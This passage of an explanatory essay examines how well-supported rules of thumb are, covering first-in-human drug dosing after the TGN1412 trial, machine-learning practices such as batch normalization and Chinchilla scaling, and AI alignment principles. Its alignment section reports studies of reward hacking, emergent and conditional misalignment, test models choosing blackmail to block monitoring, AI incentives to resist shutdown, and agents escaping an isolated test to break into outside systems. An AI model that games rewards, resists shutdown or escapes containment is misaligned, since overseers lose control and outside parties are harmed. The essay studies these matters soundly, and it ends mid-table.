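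human dose per kg = animal dose per kg × (animal weight/human weight)^0.33

For a 3-kilogram monkey and a 60-kilogram person, the multiplier is about 0.37. The assumption comes from studies of cancer drugs in the 1960s and 1970s. Later analyses of the same drugs found that a power of 0.75 fitted better, but the FDA kept 0.67 because it gives a lower dose. With 0.75, the human dose would be about 27% higher when toxicologists start from a monkey and 90% higher when they start from a 20-gram mouse.

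*Beyond Body Weight* (Mallillin, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows how weak the evidence from a few species can be. In a made-up example, data from four species are used to predict how fast people clear a drug from their blood. A straight line fits the data well (r² = 0.94) and predicts 110 millilitres a minute for a person, but the 95% prediction interval runs from about 6 to 1,970. A person is much heavier than any of the animals, so small errors in the line's slope become large errors in the prediction. Mallillin and colleagues recommend treating scaling from animals as a starting hypothesis and checking it against what is known about the drug.

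The safety factor in step 4 is meant to allow for errors of this kind. The FDA uses it because people may be more sensitive than animals, their bodies may take up more of the drug, and animals can't reveal every harm. A severe headache, for instance, may go unnoticed in a rat. Toxicologists can raise the factor if they have specific worries, or lower it for a familiar type of drug. The usual factor of ten is still a round number, and it protects volunteers only if the real difference between them and the animals is less than tenfold.

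### TGN1412

The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It acts on T cells, white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. T cells normally need two signals to become active, one through a receptor that recognizes a foreign substance and one through a receptor called CD28. TGN1412 binds to CD28 and can activate T cells without the other signal. TeGenero hoped it would mainly increase the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the immune system.

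Monkeys tolerated the drug TGN1412 at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) every week for four weeks (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). On 13 March 2006, at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy volunteers received 0.1 mg/kg, one five-hundredth of the monkeys' dose. Two others received a placebo and stayed well, according to The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*. The six who received the drug began to react within minutes. Their T cells released a flood of cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to each other. All six went into intensive care with several organs failing, but they survived.

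TeGenero had been more cautious than the rule required. *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a set of slides by the AstraZeneca toxicologist Sims, reconstructs the calculation. The monkey dose of 50 mg/kg converts to 16 mg/kg for a person, and dividing by the rule's safety factor of 10 gives 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero divided by 160 instead, which gave 0.1 mg/kg.

The staff did not give the wrong dose either. The British regulator found that they had followed the protocol and that the drug was not contaminated, according to The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*. But the protocol was poor in one respect, because staff gave the drug to all six volunteers in quick succession. Attarwala reports that the first was already ill when the sixth received it. The government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff to learn from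 the trial, and the group recommended giving such a drug to one person first and waiting, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. That precaution works even if the dose calculation is wrong, and it would probably have spared five of the six volunteers.

### Why a margin of 160 was too small

A safety margin assumes that a much smaller dose has a much smaller effect. Sims's figures show why this was not true of TGN1412 in the range that TeGenero considered. If C is the concentration of antibody in the blood, the share of CD28 receptors that it occupies is roughly

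C/(C + 1.88)

with C in nanomoles per litre. At a concentration of 1.88, the antibody occupies half of the receptors. A dose of 0.1 mg/kg is 7 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person, and in 2.5 litres of blood plasma it gives a concentration of 18.7. The same calculation for other doses gives:

| Dose (mg/kg) | Receptors occupied |
|---|---|
| 16 | 99.9% |
| 1.6 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 9% |

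The formula ignores the antibody that binding removes from the blood, so the true shares at the two lowest doses are a little smaller. Even so, when TeGenero divided the dose by 160, it reduced the share of occupied receptors only from nearly all to 90%. That may be a sensible starting point for a drug that blocks a receptor, but TGN1412 activates its receptor, and Sims suggests that less than 10% would have been more appropriate.

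The monkeys' receptors must have been almost fully occupied too, yet the animals stayed healthy. TeGenero had chosen them because it believed that the relevant part of CD28 was identical in monkeys and people. Attarwala cites later reviewers who found differences of up to 4% in the region where TGN1412 binds. Later laboratory work pointed to another explanation, which most immunologists now accept. In people, the memory T cells that release large amounts of cytokines carry CD28, but in these monkeys the same cells lack it. Toxicologists can't correct for a reaction that the monkeys lack by dividing the dose that the monkeys tolerated.

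Duff's group concluded that the drug had harmed the volunteers by acting on its intended target, according to Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*. The group considered any drug that acts specifically on human biology inherently hazardous, because it will have weaker effects in other animals. Animal tests of such a drug fall outside the conditions in which the usual margin had worked. There were some hints of the danger beforehand, since cytokine levels had risen moderately in the monkeys and the company's own briefing document for investigators mentioned that a dangerous cytokine release was possible.

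Accounts differ on whether TeGenero also considered the minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the smallest dose likely to have any effect. Attarwala lists MABEL among the grounds for choosing 0.1 mg/kg, but Sims's reconstruction makes it hard to believe that it had any influence. The dose follows exactly from the monkey data and the factor of 160, and Sims marks the adjustments for differences in potency between species as "not done". When Sims applies MABEL to the data, the result is 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of the dose chosen. The FDA's 2005 guidance has no step called MABEL.

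A margin on the dose also does not protect against harm that takes a long time to appear. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, caused no toxic reactions in animals at a hundred times the human dose, and 43 patients took it for two or four weeks without obvious liver damage. In the thirteenth week of a later trial, one patient's liver began to fail. Doctors stopped the drug for everyone, but other patients still became ill. Five died, and two survived only because they received liver transplants. Researchers later saw similar damage in woodchucks from about the twelfth week, so longer animal tests in the right species might have given a warning.

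### Starting from the smallest effect

After TGN1412, regulators and companies turned to MABEL for drugs of this type. *Biotherapeutics*, a review of safety testing for antibodies, defines it as the lowest dose or concentration that produces pharmacological activity in animals, people or their cells. Sims argues that the old method leads toxicologists to the highest dose they believe is safe, and that they would do better to start with the lowest dose they believe is active.

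Sims estimates this dose for TGN1412 in two ways. In the laboratory, the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived made human T cells multiply at 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. Reaching that concentration in a person's 2.5 litres of plasma takes 0.25 milligrams, or about 0.003 mg/kg. The second method, which limits the dose to one that occupies no more than 10% of the receptors, gives about 0.001 mg/kg. Toxicologists would take the lower figure. Both methods rely on human cells or receptors, so they could have worked even though the monkey results were misleading.

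A lower starting dose would not have made TGN1412 safe. Doctors raise the dose step by step in these trials, and if they had tripled it each time from 0.001 mg/kg, they would have passed 0.1 mg/kg at the fifth increase. The volunteers' safety would have depended on whether milder symptoms appeared at the lower doses and whether the doctors acted on them. Sims warns that some drugs have almost no effect up to a certain dose and a strong effect just above it. One suggested precaution is to split a dose over three days, giving 10% on the first, 30% on the second and the rest on the third.

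MABEL also requires more judgment than dividing by ten. Toxicologists have to decide which effect to measure, in which cells, and how much of it is acceptable. These choices matter a great deal for T-cell bispecifics, a newer class of cancer drugs that attach to a T cell with one arm and a cancer cell with the other, so that the T cell kills the cancer cell. A tiny number of these links can be enough. *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports that, for this drug, the concentration that would occupy 10% of the receptors on T cells was 40,000 times higher than the concentration that produced a tenth of the maximum killing effect in the laboratory. A limit of 10% occupancy would have given the TGN1412 volunteers a far lower dose, but for bispecifics the same limit can lead to a first dose near or above the highest that patients can tolerate.

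### The price of caution

A first dose that is too low also harms cancer patients. They usually join these trials when other treatments have stopped working, and a patient given a hundredth of the useful dose is unlikely to benefit. Wearne (2024), in *Overview of CDER Nonclinical Resources and Guidance for Approaching First-in-Human (FIH) Studies*, explains that an international guideline advises developers to consider the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) for cancer drugs that stimulate the immune system. Wearne also refers developers to a 2016 review in which FDA scientists compared first doses of immune-activating drugs with the doses that patients later tolerated.

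The FDA scientists found that MABEL was too cautious for many drugs. For 44% of the antibodies they examined, the first dose was at least 100 times lower than doses that patients later received safely. But several of the antibodies would have had an unsafe first dose if developers had followed the old rule and started at a tenth of the NOAEL, or at a sixth of the highest dose that caused no severe harm in animals. Developers couldn't have identified those antibodies from the animal results alone.

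More recent FDA work suggests that the effect of a rule of thumb depends on the type of drug. *Pharmacokinetic Models for First-in-Human (FIH) Dose Selection* (Saber, 2023) presents preliminary results for a simple method that calculates the dose needed to reach an active concentration in the blood. For ordinary antibodies, the calculated first doses were 150 to 36,000 times lower than doses that people had received. For bispecifics and related drugs, they were only 4 to 600 times lower when developers had picked a relevant and sensitive laboratory test. When Saber used an average of all the available tests instead, many of the first doses came too close to the highest known safe dose, or exceeded it.

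Covering a margin of 36,000 takes a long time, because doctors who triple the dose at each step need ten steps. Saber found a possible shortcut for antibodies that resemble existing drugs. Pembrolizumab, a widely used cancer antibody, has a recommended dose of 200 milligrams every three weeks. The simple method would have set the starting dose at about 0.26 milligrams. When Saber based the calculation on blood levels of a closely related drug, the result was between 163 and 245 milligrams, so even with a tenfold margin the first patients would have received a plausible dose. Nobody could have done this for TGN1412, because people had never taken a closely related drug. Saber also found too few closely related bispecifics to try it on them.

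MABEL remains the usual choice for new immune-stimulating drugs. Prajapati, Betts and Stebbings (2026), in *Immunocytokines in cancer*, still recommend it as the main method, though they acknowledge that it can be conservative.

The case against wide margins is stronger for small-molecule cancer drugs, which are mostly pills. Developers normally start trials of these drugs at a tenth of the dose that is severely toxic to 10% of rodents, or at a sixth of the highest dose that isn't severely toxic to another species. *An IQ consortium analysis of starting dose selection* (Jessen, Cornwell and colleagues, 2023) examines data on 92 such drugs from 12 companies to see what would have happened if each trial had started at the human equivalent of the NOAEL (the highest dose with no observed adverse effects in animals), with no safety factor.

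They could answer this for 66 of the drugs. Patients would have tolerated the higher starting dose for 54 of them. For the other 12, it would have exceeded the highest tolerated or recommended dose, usually by a factor of three or less but in one case by a factor of about 20. For the 54 drugs, starting higher would have saved an average of 2.3 dose increases and about 21 weeks.

If each step involves three patients, the usual minimum, dropping the margin would have spared about 370 patients (54 × 2.3 × 3) a dose that was probably too low to help them and given 36 (12 × 3) a dose that was too high. Dropping it is worthwhile if an excessive first dose is less than about ten times as bad as an ineffective one. Patients with advanced cancer might accept that exchange. Healthy volunteers get no medical benefit from a higher dose, so these numbers are no reason to remove their margin.

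Jessen and most of the other researchers work for drug companies, which gain from shorter trials. The researchers could not apply the method to 26 of the 92 drugs, mainly because there was no usable NOAEL. Their data also support keeping some of the caution. Without a margin, only 3 of the 42 drugs for which companies had used the standard starting doses would have exceeded the limit, compared with 9 of the 24 for which companies had chosen another method, such as MABEL. Toxicologists had apparently recognized many of the riskier drugs before any patient took them, so Jessen and colleagues favour starting at the NOAEL only where nobody has a specific reason to be more careful.

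## Which rules of machine learning practice lasted, and which misled?

Chemists rarely find out what would have become of the molecules they rejected, but machine learning researchers can often train the same network with and without a technique, and so build a comparison set in days. Even so, many techniques became standard before anyone had tested the reasons for using them.

### The alchemy dispute

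In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, compared machine learning to alchemy in an award talk at a leading AI conference. According to *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?* (2018), a blog post about the dispute, Rahimi argued that researchers don't know why some algorithms work and others don't, and that they lack rigorous criteria for choosing one design over another.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that working devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. LeCun also considered Rahimi's attitude dangerous, because researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years when nobody could guarantee that training would succeed, even though the networks worked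 well in practice.

LeCun worried that researchers would discard good rules, while Rahimi was concerned about their trust in bad ones. LeCun's historical examples are all successes, and he doesn't compare them with unexplained techniques that came to nothing. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi denied wanting mathematics for its own sake and asked for simple experiments and theorems that researchers could share.

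### Batch normalization

One technique in Rahimi's talk was batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google had introduced in 2015. A network processes an image in layers, each of which passes numbers to the next, and it trains on a small batch of images at a time. For each of these numbers, batch normalization subtracts the average over the batch and divides by the standard deviation. If a number has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images, they become about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network can then rescale them with learned weights.

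Networks with batch normalization trained faster and more reliably. Ioffe and Szegedy argued that whenever the early layers learn something, the later layers receive different inputs and have to readjust. They called this "internal covariate shift" and claimed that normalization reduces it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation that batch normalization helps by making the inputs to each layer more stable. They trained one image classifier without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalization. The noise had a different average and spread at every training step, so the later layers received less stable inputs than in the network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalized one, and much better than the plain one. When they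 added the same noise to the plain network, it couldn't train.

They also tried a broader definition of the shift, measuring how much a layer's gradient (the direction in which training would move its weights) changed when the earlier layers were updated. Networks with batch normalization often had more of this shift than networks without it.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change. Each training step follows the slope at the current point, so a large step is safe only if the slope stays roughly the same along the way. They measured a large improvement in smoothness and proved that it occurs under certain conditions. Researchers have offered other explanations. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the speed to training the length and direction of the weights separately.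 The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) still recommends the technique but says the original explanation seems invalid.

The wrong explanation could have misled people about which other methods would work. Santurkar and colleagues tried several kinds of normalization that made the layers' inputs less stable than they were without normalization, and these improved training about as much as batch normalization did. Someone who believed the wrong explanation would have had no reason to try them.

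Batch normalization also has a practical weakness, because the result for one example depends on the others in its batch. This dependence causes bugs when developers spread training over many machines, and it suits text poorly. Language models now commonly use methods that normalize each token separately. One of these, RMSNorm, is part of the design that *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) calls modern. Normalization has therefore lasted, but normalizing across a batch has become much less common.

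### More parameters than data

Neural networks often predicted new data well even when they had more parameters (adjustable numbers, such as weights) than training examples and made no errors on those examples. Textbooks had long warned that a model that fits its training data perfectly is probably overfitted, like the most flexible of the London temperature curves, and will predict new data badly.

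Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, trained simple models of increasing size on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. At first, errors on new images fell and then rose, as textbooks describe. They peaked when the model had 10,000 parameters, just enough to fit every training image, and at that size it was useless on new ones. As the models grew further, the errors fell again, eventually below those of the best small model. Belkin and colleagues called this pattern "double descent".

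Their explanation is that a model with barely enough parameters needs extreme weights to fit the data, while a larger one can fit it exactly in many ways. Suppose a model must fit one observation, in which a feature has the value 0.1 and the outcome is 1. If the model has a single weight, that weight must be 10, and a change of 0.1 in the feature moves the prediction by 1. If the model also has a second feature, with the value 1 and its own weight, many pairs of weights fit exactly, and the smallest pair is about 0.1 and 0.99. With that pair, a change of 0.1 in either feature moves the prediction by at most about 0.1.

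The benefit depends on the training method favoring small weights. Belkin and colleagues built that preference into their simple models, but for ordinary neural networks they could only say that their results were compatible with it.

The textbook warning still holds for models too small to fit all their training data. The number of parameters needed to do so is roughly the number of examples multiplied by the number of possible classes. For ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand classes, that is about a billion parameters, and Belkin and colleagues noted that many networks trained on ImageNet were smaller. The warning usually applies to large language models too, since developers train them on far more tokens than the models have parameters.

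Researchers had seen parts of this pattern decades earlier, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites work going back to 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest that others missed it because statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features or deliberately restrained their models, and both practices hide the peak. People who followed the rule therefore produced little evidence against it, much as chemists who obey the Rule of Five do. Developers can still guard against overfitting by testing on data kept out of training, but having more parameters than examples is no longer enough reason to reject a model.

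### Dividing a computing budget

Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. With a fixed amount of compute, developers can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more text. They rarely have enough compute to train their largest model twice, so they extrapolate from small experiments.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that most of any extra computing power should go into larger models. If C is the budget, their results were

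N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With ten times the computing budget, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Several companies then built very large models and trained each on about 300 billion tokens.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models. They found that model size and the amount of training text should each grow with the computing budget raised to a power of about 0.5. With ten times the budget, each should grow about 3.2 times. They tested this by training Chinchilla on the same budget as an earlier model, Gopher.

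| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat all three larger models on a wide range of tasks. This was strong evidence, because Hoffmann and colleagues had chosen its size by extrapolating from smaller models, and the prediction could have failed. Developers adopted "20 tokens per parameter" as a rule of thumb.

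Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier result mainly on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for short and long runs. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this by imitating the 2020 experiments and correcting one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

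| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 experiments | 0.835 |
| Counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero | 0.602 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.571 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size instead, with no lowering | 0.497 |

Hoffmann and colleagues had a better rule than Kaplan and colleagues, but they wrongly attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule. Matching the schedule to each run made little difference. Kaplan and colleagues' main errors were worst in small models. Leaving the last layer out of their count of computation, for example, missed about 10% of the total in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. The trend they fitted was partly due to these errors, and other developers then extended it to models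 more than a hundred times larger than any in the experiments.

### How solid is the figure of 20?

Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best division in three ways, and one of them didn't agree with the other two. It used a formula for the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and fitted the formula again:

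loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The original formula of Hoffmann and colleagues implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the discrepancy arose because the fitting program had stopped too early. The same fault made the margin of error implausibly narrow, since a margin that small would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula gives a best ratio of around 20, which agrees with the results of the other two methods.

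*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) identified another problem in the 2022 paper, whose parameter counts differed by up to 15% from those implied by its descriptions of the models. Correcting them left the ratio at about 20, which is reassuring about the arithmetic. But both checks reused the 2022 experiments, so they can't show whether 20 is right for other kinds of text or other model designs.

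Recent work suggests that the best number of tokens per parameter depends partly on how developers split text into tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports results from about 1,300 models trained with tokens of different lengths. The best amount of text per parameter stayed nearly constant when measured in bytes, each of which is roughly one character of English. For one compute budget, it was about 60 bytes per parameter. That is about 13 tokens per parameter if a token averages 4.57 bytes, as in one popular system, but 60 if each character is a token.

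Researchers also disagree about whether the best ratio stays constant as budgets grow. Two 2026 papers analyzed the same experiments. *Neural Scaling Universality* found that the model and the data should grow equally, as Hoffmann and colleagues had. *Skaling* found that the ratio should fall. In its extrapolation to ten times the largest budget in the data, a formula of the 2022 type gave about 380 tokens per parameter, while the alternatives gave 20 to 40. A developer can't settle this with more small runs alone, because the methods' results differ most beyond the range of the data.

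### Departing from the rule on purpose

Most developers now use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Huang and colleagues collected figures for 257 models. Apart from designs that use only some of their parameters for each token, the medians were:

| Model size | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| 10 to 100 billion | 210 |

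These developers haven't refuted the rule. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but they also have to pay for every token the model processes once people use it, which takes about 2N operations. The corrected formula shows how this changes the choice. Both models below have the same predicted loss:

| | Best for training alone | Half the size |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 73 billion | 36.5 billion |
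| Training tokens | 1.34 trillion | 3.38 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 18 | 93 |
| Training operations | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.4 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token in use | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.7 × 10¹¹ |

The smaller model takes about 26% more computation to train, but it makes up the difference after processing about 2 trillion tokens. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would reach that point in three weeks.

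*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) worked out this trade-off in general and confirmed that small models keep improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. It also found that formulas fitted in the usual way overestimate the benefit of extra text in such long runs, so the smaller model in the example may need more text than the table suggests. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives another reason to train small models for longer. If developers plan to have a model attempt each problem many times, each attempt has to use little compute.

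The ratio of 20 is still used as a reference point. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) uses it to define a standard amount of training, but cautions that the best ratio for its own models may be different.

### Defences that passed the usual tests

A wrong belief about security can leave people exposed to an attacker. An adversarial image has been altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers have proposed many defences against such images, and for years they commonly tested these defences against a standard set of known attacks. The implicit rule of thumb was that a defence that withstood those attacks was probably sound.

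Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested that rule in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and designed attacks for each one. Seven shared a weakness that made standard attacks fail without making the classifier robust. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial images.

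Researchers then began to design attacks on their own defences, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 of the newer defences they examined, even though the inventors had tried to test them in this way. The inventors had a conflict of interest, since a stronger attack would have ruined their own result. They may also have kept adjusting each defence until it passed, which would have made the test a less reliable measure of the defence's strength, as Goodhart's law predicts.

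The same thing has since happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr and colleagues, tested 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating these models. Most of the defences' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

These counts show that passing a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence is secure against an attacker who can study it first. They are not failure rates for defences in general, because the researchers chose which defences to examine.

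### Turning a rule of thumb into a calculation

Developers have to choose a learning rate before they train a model. If it is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, training takes too long. The best value usually changes with the size of the network, so for years developers guessed it from experience or copied it from similar models.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues replaced part of this guesswork with a calculation, which they presented in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). Their method is called maximal update parametrization, or muP. Suppose that a unit in the network adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. Under Adam, a common training method, one step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. If these movements all push the sum in the same direction, the sum changes by an amount proportional to

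η × n

To keep that change the same as the network gets wider, developers should make the learning rate η proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of units per layer. If 0.008 is best for layers with 256 units, layers with 4,096 units, which are 16 times wider, should use 0.0005. The full method has separate rules for the first and last layers and for the starting weights.

Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model did better than the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as the training. Because the rule has a derivation, users can see what it assumes. For example, it covers changes in a network's width, but not in its depth or length of training. Nolan Dey and colleagues extended the approach to deeper networks in *Don't be lazy* (2025).

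A derivation can still rest on an assumption that fails in practice. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (2025), Atli Kosson and colleagues tested whether weight updates line up with the inputs as muP's theory requires. In realistic language model training, the updates lined up only briefly at the start. After that, successful learning rate transfer was mostly due to weight decay, a routine step that keeps shrinking the weights. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace muP with a different learning rate warm-up.

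Developers who use muP without weight decay, or with a different form of it, therefore can't assume that the learning rate will transfer. They can check by tuning at two or three small sizes before the expensive run. Huang and colleagues went further in their 2026 experiments, using earlier runs to predict good settings and then retuning the learning rate for every model size and every amount of text.

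## What rules of thumb guide AI alignment, and what supports them?

Developers who follow a rule for keeping AI systems safe rely on experience with weaker models. Unlike developers choosing a learning rate, they often have no easy way to find out whether the rule will hold for a stronger model. Some alignment rules are general arguments that predate today's language models. Others are working habits, and since 2025 researchers have tested several of these by training models with and without them.

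### Three principles from Arbital

Arbital was a website of explanatory articles where Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, and others collected general principles for designing very capable AI. The guidelines in Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* reserve the word "principle" for ideas that have informed more than one design proposal and that more than one person thinks are good. An idea can meet that standard without ever having prevented a failure.

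The broadest principle is that developers are more likely to align an AI if they understand what happens inside it. This principle has motivated proposals such as building systems that represent their preferences explicitly, in a form people can read. The version of *Understandability principle* on the forum LessWrong concedes that the principle "may verge on being an applause light", meaning a phrase that wins approval without telling anyone what to do.

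The minimality principle is to build an AI with no more capability than its task needs, because each increase in power brings some increase in danger. It concerns dangerous kinds of thinking more than risky-looking actions. An AI asked to design a better engine might hit on manipulating people if it searches every field for ways to reach its goal. LessWrong's *Minimality principle* recommends confining routine searches to one field and requiring operators to approve each wider search and check its results. Developers of general-purpose language models do roughly the opposite, since they offer one model for thousands of tasks.

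The non-adversarial principle holds that developers should never build an AI that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, designers who add an off switch should first work out how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard it. Guards alone are a poor plan because an AI that searches for a way around them may find one its designers never imagined.

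Nobody yet knows how to follow this rule completely. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve the goal otherwise. If designers make the AI want to have an off switch, it may still not want anyone to press it. If they make it want people to have their way about the switch, it may try to change what people want.

Anthropic's interpretability team has provided some evidence about the advice to understand a model first. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the team was moving from full explanations of neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, and the team was having more success with tools that turn a network's internal activity into readable text. Anthropic now uses these tools to build monitors, though the team doesn't consider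 them reliable enough to be the main defence.

A well-funded specialist team could not meet the rule "understand the model first", if the rule means that developers should fully explain a model before they build or release it, and its company released models anyway. The team changed its priorities to pursue what would help soonest, which doesn't prove that full understanding is impossible. The change also supports a weaker version of the rule, because partial understanding has already produced something useful. In Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky had put the chance of "basic mind-reading", such as detecting that a model's statements contradict its beliefs, at about 50% if transformative AI was less than a decade away. He also warned that developers who train against such a detector may select models that only look safe inside.

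### Never rewarding cheating

A model "reward hacks" when it gets a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. Developers try not to reward this because the model would do it more. They also want to avoid emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Models that learned to write insecure code, for instance, also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

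In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether cheating spreads in the same way. They used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that honest solutions would tend to fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat. They then put the models in invented situations, including one where a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague for breaking securities law. Misalignment rose in runs where the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never discovered cheating. Models trained on a version without loopholes also scored low on misalignment.

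This is better support than most rules of thumb have, because the experiment includes a comparison set. But it involves a single base model and deliberate hints, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial training. Developers also can't follow the rule perfectly, since they can only withhold rewards from cheating that they or their scoring programs recognize.

### Training away bad behaviour when it appears

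When developers notice that a model behaves badly, they usually train it on examples of good behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. They asked it eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and it almost never gave a misaligned answer. When they added a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) to format answers as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers to the same questions was ten times higher, at 0.41%.

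That rate is about ten answers in 2,400, so the training had removed most of the problem. Models trained on a mixture that was 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers 25% of the time under the same prompt. But a developer who asked only ordinary questions would have concluded that the problem was gone. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, because the bad behaviour returns when something in the prompt resembles the original training data.

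### Filtering the training data

Developers can also leave material out of the training data, which Karnofsky lists among several ways to limit what an AI can do. Some direct evidence supports doing this to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, reports that filtering pretraining data gives openly released models safeguards that resist tampering. Filtering can't help, though, if someone later supplies the missing facts in a prompt.

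Filtering out examples of bad behaviour is less dependable, because a filter that misses some of them may only hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary conversation in different proportions. Without the Python instruction, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. With it, the rates were much higher:

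| Share of insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Reducing the share of bad examples from 90% to 20% therefore made little difference to GPT-4o. Some misalignment remained even at 5%.

The cue can be ordinary. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

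### Testing in isolation

Developers often test AI agents on computers that are cut off from the internet, so that a mistake or an attack does little damage. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported a case of the harm they want to prevent, in which OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test communicated with one another and broke into another company's systems.

The non-adversarial principle treats isolation as a fallback. Engineers put a concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, but they don't plan on the core melting. Arbital recommends that AI developers likewise isolate a new system but design it as though the isolation might fail. If the system does try to escape, they should find out which of their assumptions was wrong. Isolation doesn't prove that a system is safe, but that is no reason to remove it.

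### How strong is the support for each rule?

Hatton's three categories of coding rule, which are style, plausible but unmeasured, and tied to observed failures, also fit these rules:

| Rule | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what happens inside the system | Style in its broadest form, plausible in narrower ones | Almost any result is compatible with the broad version, while particular monitoring tools can be tested |
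| Build no more capability than the task needs | Plausible but unmeasured | It rests on an argument that danger rises with power |
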